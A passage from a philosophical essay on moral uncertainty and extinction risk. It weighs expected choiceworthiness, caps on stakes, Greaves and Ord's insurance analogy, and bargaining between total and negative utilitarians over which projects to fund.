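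Baker doubts that proponents can just borrow a solution from decision theory. One idea is to cap how much any view's stakes can count. But if one view's stakes are 100,000 and another's are 10,000, both may be so close to the cap that they count almost equally. Someone with 49% credence in the first view and 51% in the second would then follow the second, although ten times as much is at stake on the first. Another idea is to ignore views that we know to be false. But if we multiply all of a view's stakes by a million, the new version supports the same choices for the same reasons, so we have little evidence against it apart from a feeling that its stakes are exaggerated.

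Greaves and Ord agree that the rule sometimes gives absurd results. For example, a tiny credence that setting cats on fire is wonderful should not lead anyone to do it. But it is sensible to insure a home against a fire that probably won't happen, and they think their extinction case is more like insurance. They argue that an honest inquirer should give total and critical-level views at least 1% credence. They add that most people already think extinction would be very bad, so following the total view here does not require anything those people find repugnant.

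This defence is good when the total view has a credence of 5% or 10%, but poor when the argument would work just as well at one in 100 million. It also depends partly on people welcoming the conclusion. If negative utilitarianism had a unit 100 times as large, a credence of 13% in it would make extinction better than survival, which most people would find repugnant. Because 13% is not tiny, someone who accepts expected choiceworthiness for the total view cannot dismiss this result as fanaticism and has to explain why the larger unit is wrong. Expected choiceworthiness is a reasonable rule for people with moderate credences in several views, but it cannot show that survival is good unless we can defend a way of comparing those views.

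### Compromise between people

Greaves and Ord note that we could also apply their approach to a group whose members disagree. But the members may each be certain of their own view, and the group has no shared credences to put into the formula. Counting how many people hold each view gives numbers that look like credences, but a view's popularity may be poor evidence that it is true. People can also refuse to cooperate, and can object that someone else's decision imposes a risk on them.

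Bargaining fits disagreement between people better than it fits one person's doubts. When two people disagree, the disagreement point is what each of them would do without a deal. It is unclear what that point should be when one person is uncertain, because nobody is really bargaining.

Suppose that a total utilitarian and a negative utilitarian each have enough money for one of the three projects, and that a second grant to the same project does as much good as the first. Without a deal, the total utilitarian funds biosecurity and the negative utilitarian funds suffering prevention, which together are worth 122 on the total view and 24 on the negative view. If they agree to both fund peace work, the result is worth 146 on the total view and 48 on the negative view. Both should prefer this, even though neither doubts their own moral view.

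The two utilitarians also have to trust each other. If the negative utilitarian pays for peace work, the total utilitarian could raise the total view's score from 146 to 165 by secretly switching to biosecurity. The negative utilitarian could likewise gain by switching to suffering prevention. If both switch, the result is the same as if they had made no deal. A single person who is uncertain between the two views doesn't have this problem, but people with different values need contracts, a good reputation or a habit of keeping their word.

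DiGiovanni hopes that people with different moral views can work together on reducing s-risks, improving the course of the future and preventing catastrophes short of extinction, instead of working against each other on extinction risk. Total and negative utilitarians can both support reducing s-risks if doing so does not otherwise make the future worse, and both have reasons to avoid war apart from its effect on extinction risk.

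Some people will reject even this compromise. A negative utilitarian who expects survivors to spread suffering through space could judge peace work harmful overall, because it makes survival more likely. The total utilitarian would then have to offer something narrower in return for support on biosecurity, such as funding safeguards against AI systems that threaten to create suffering.
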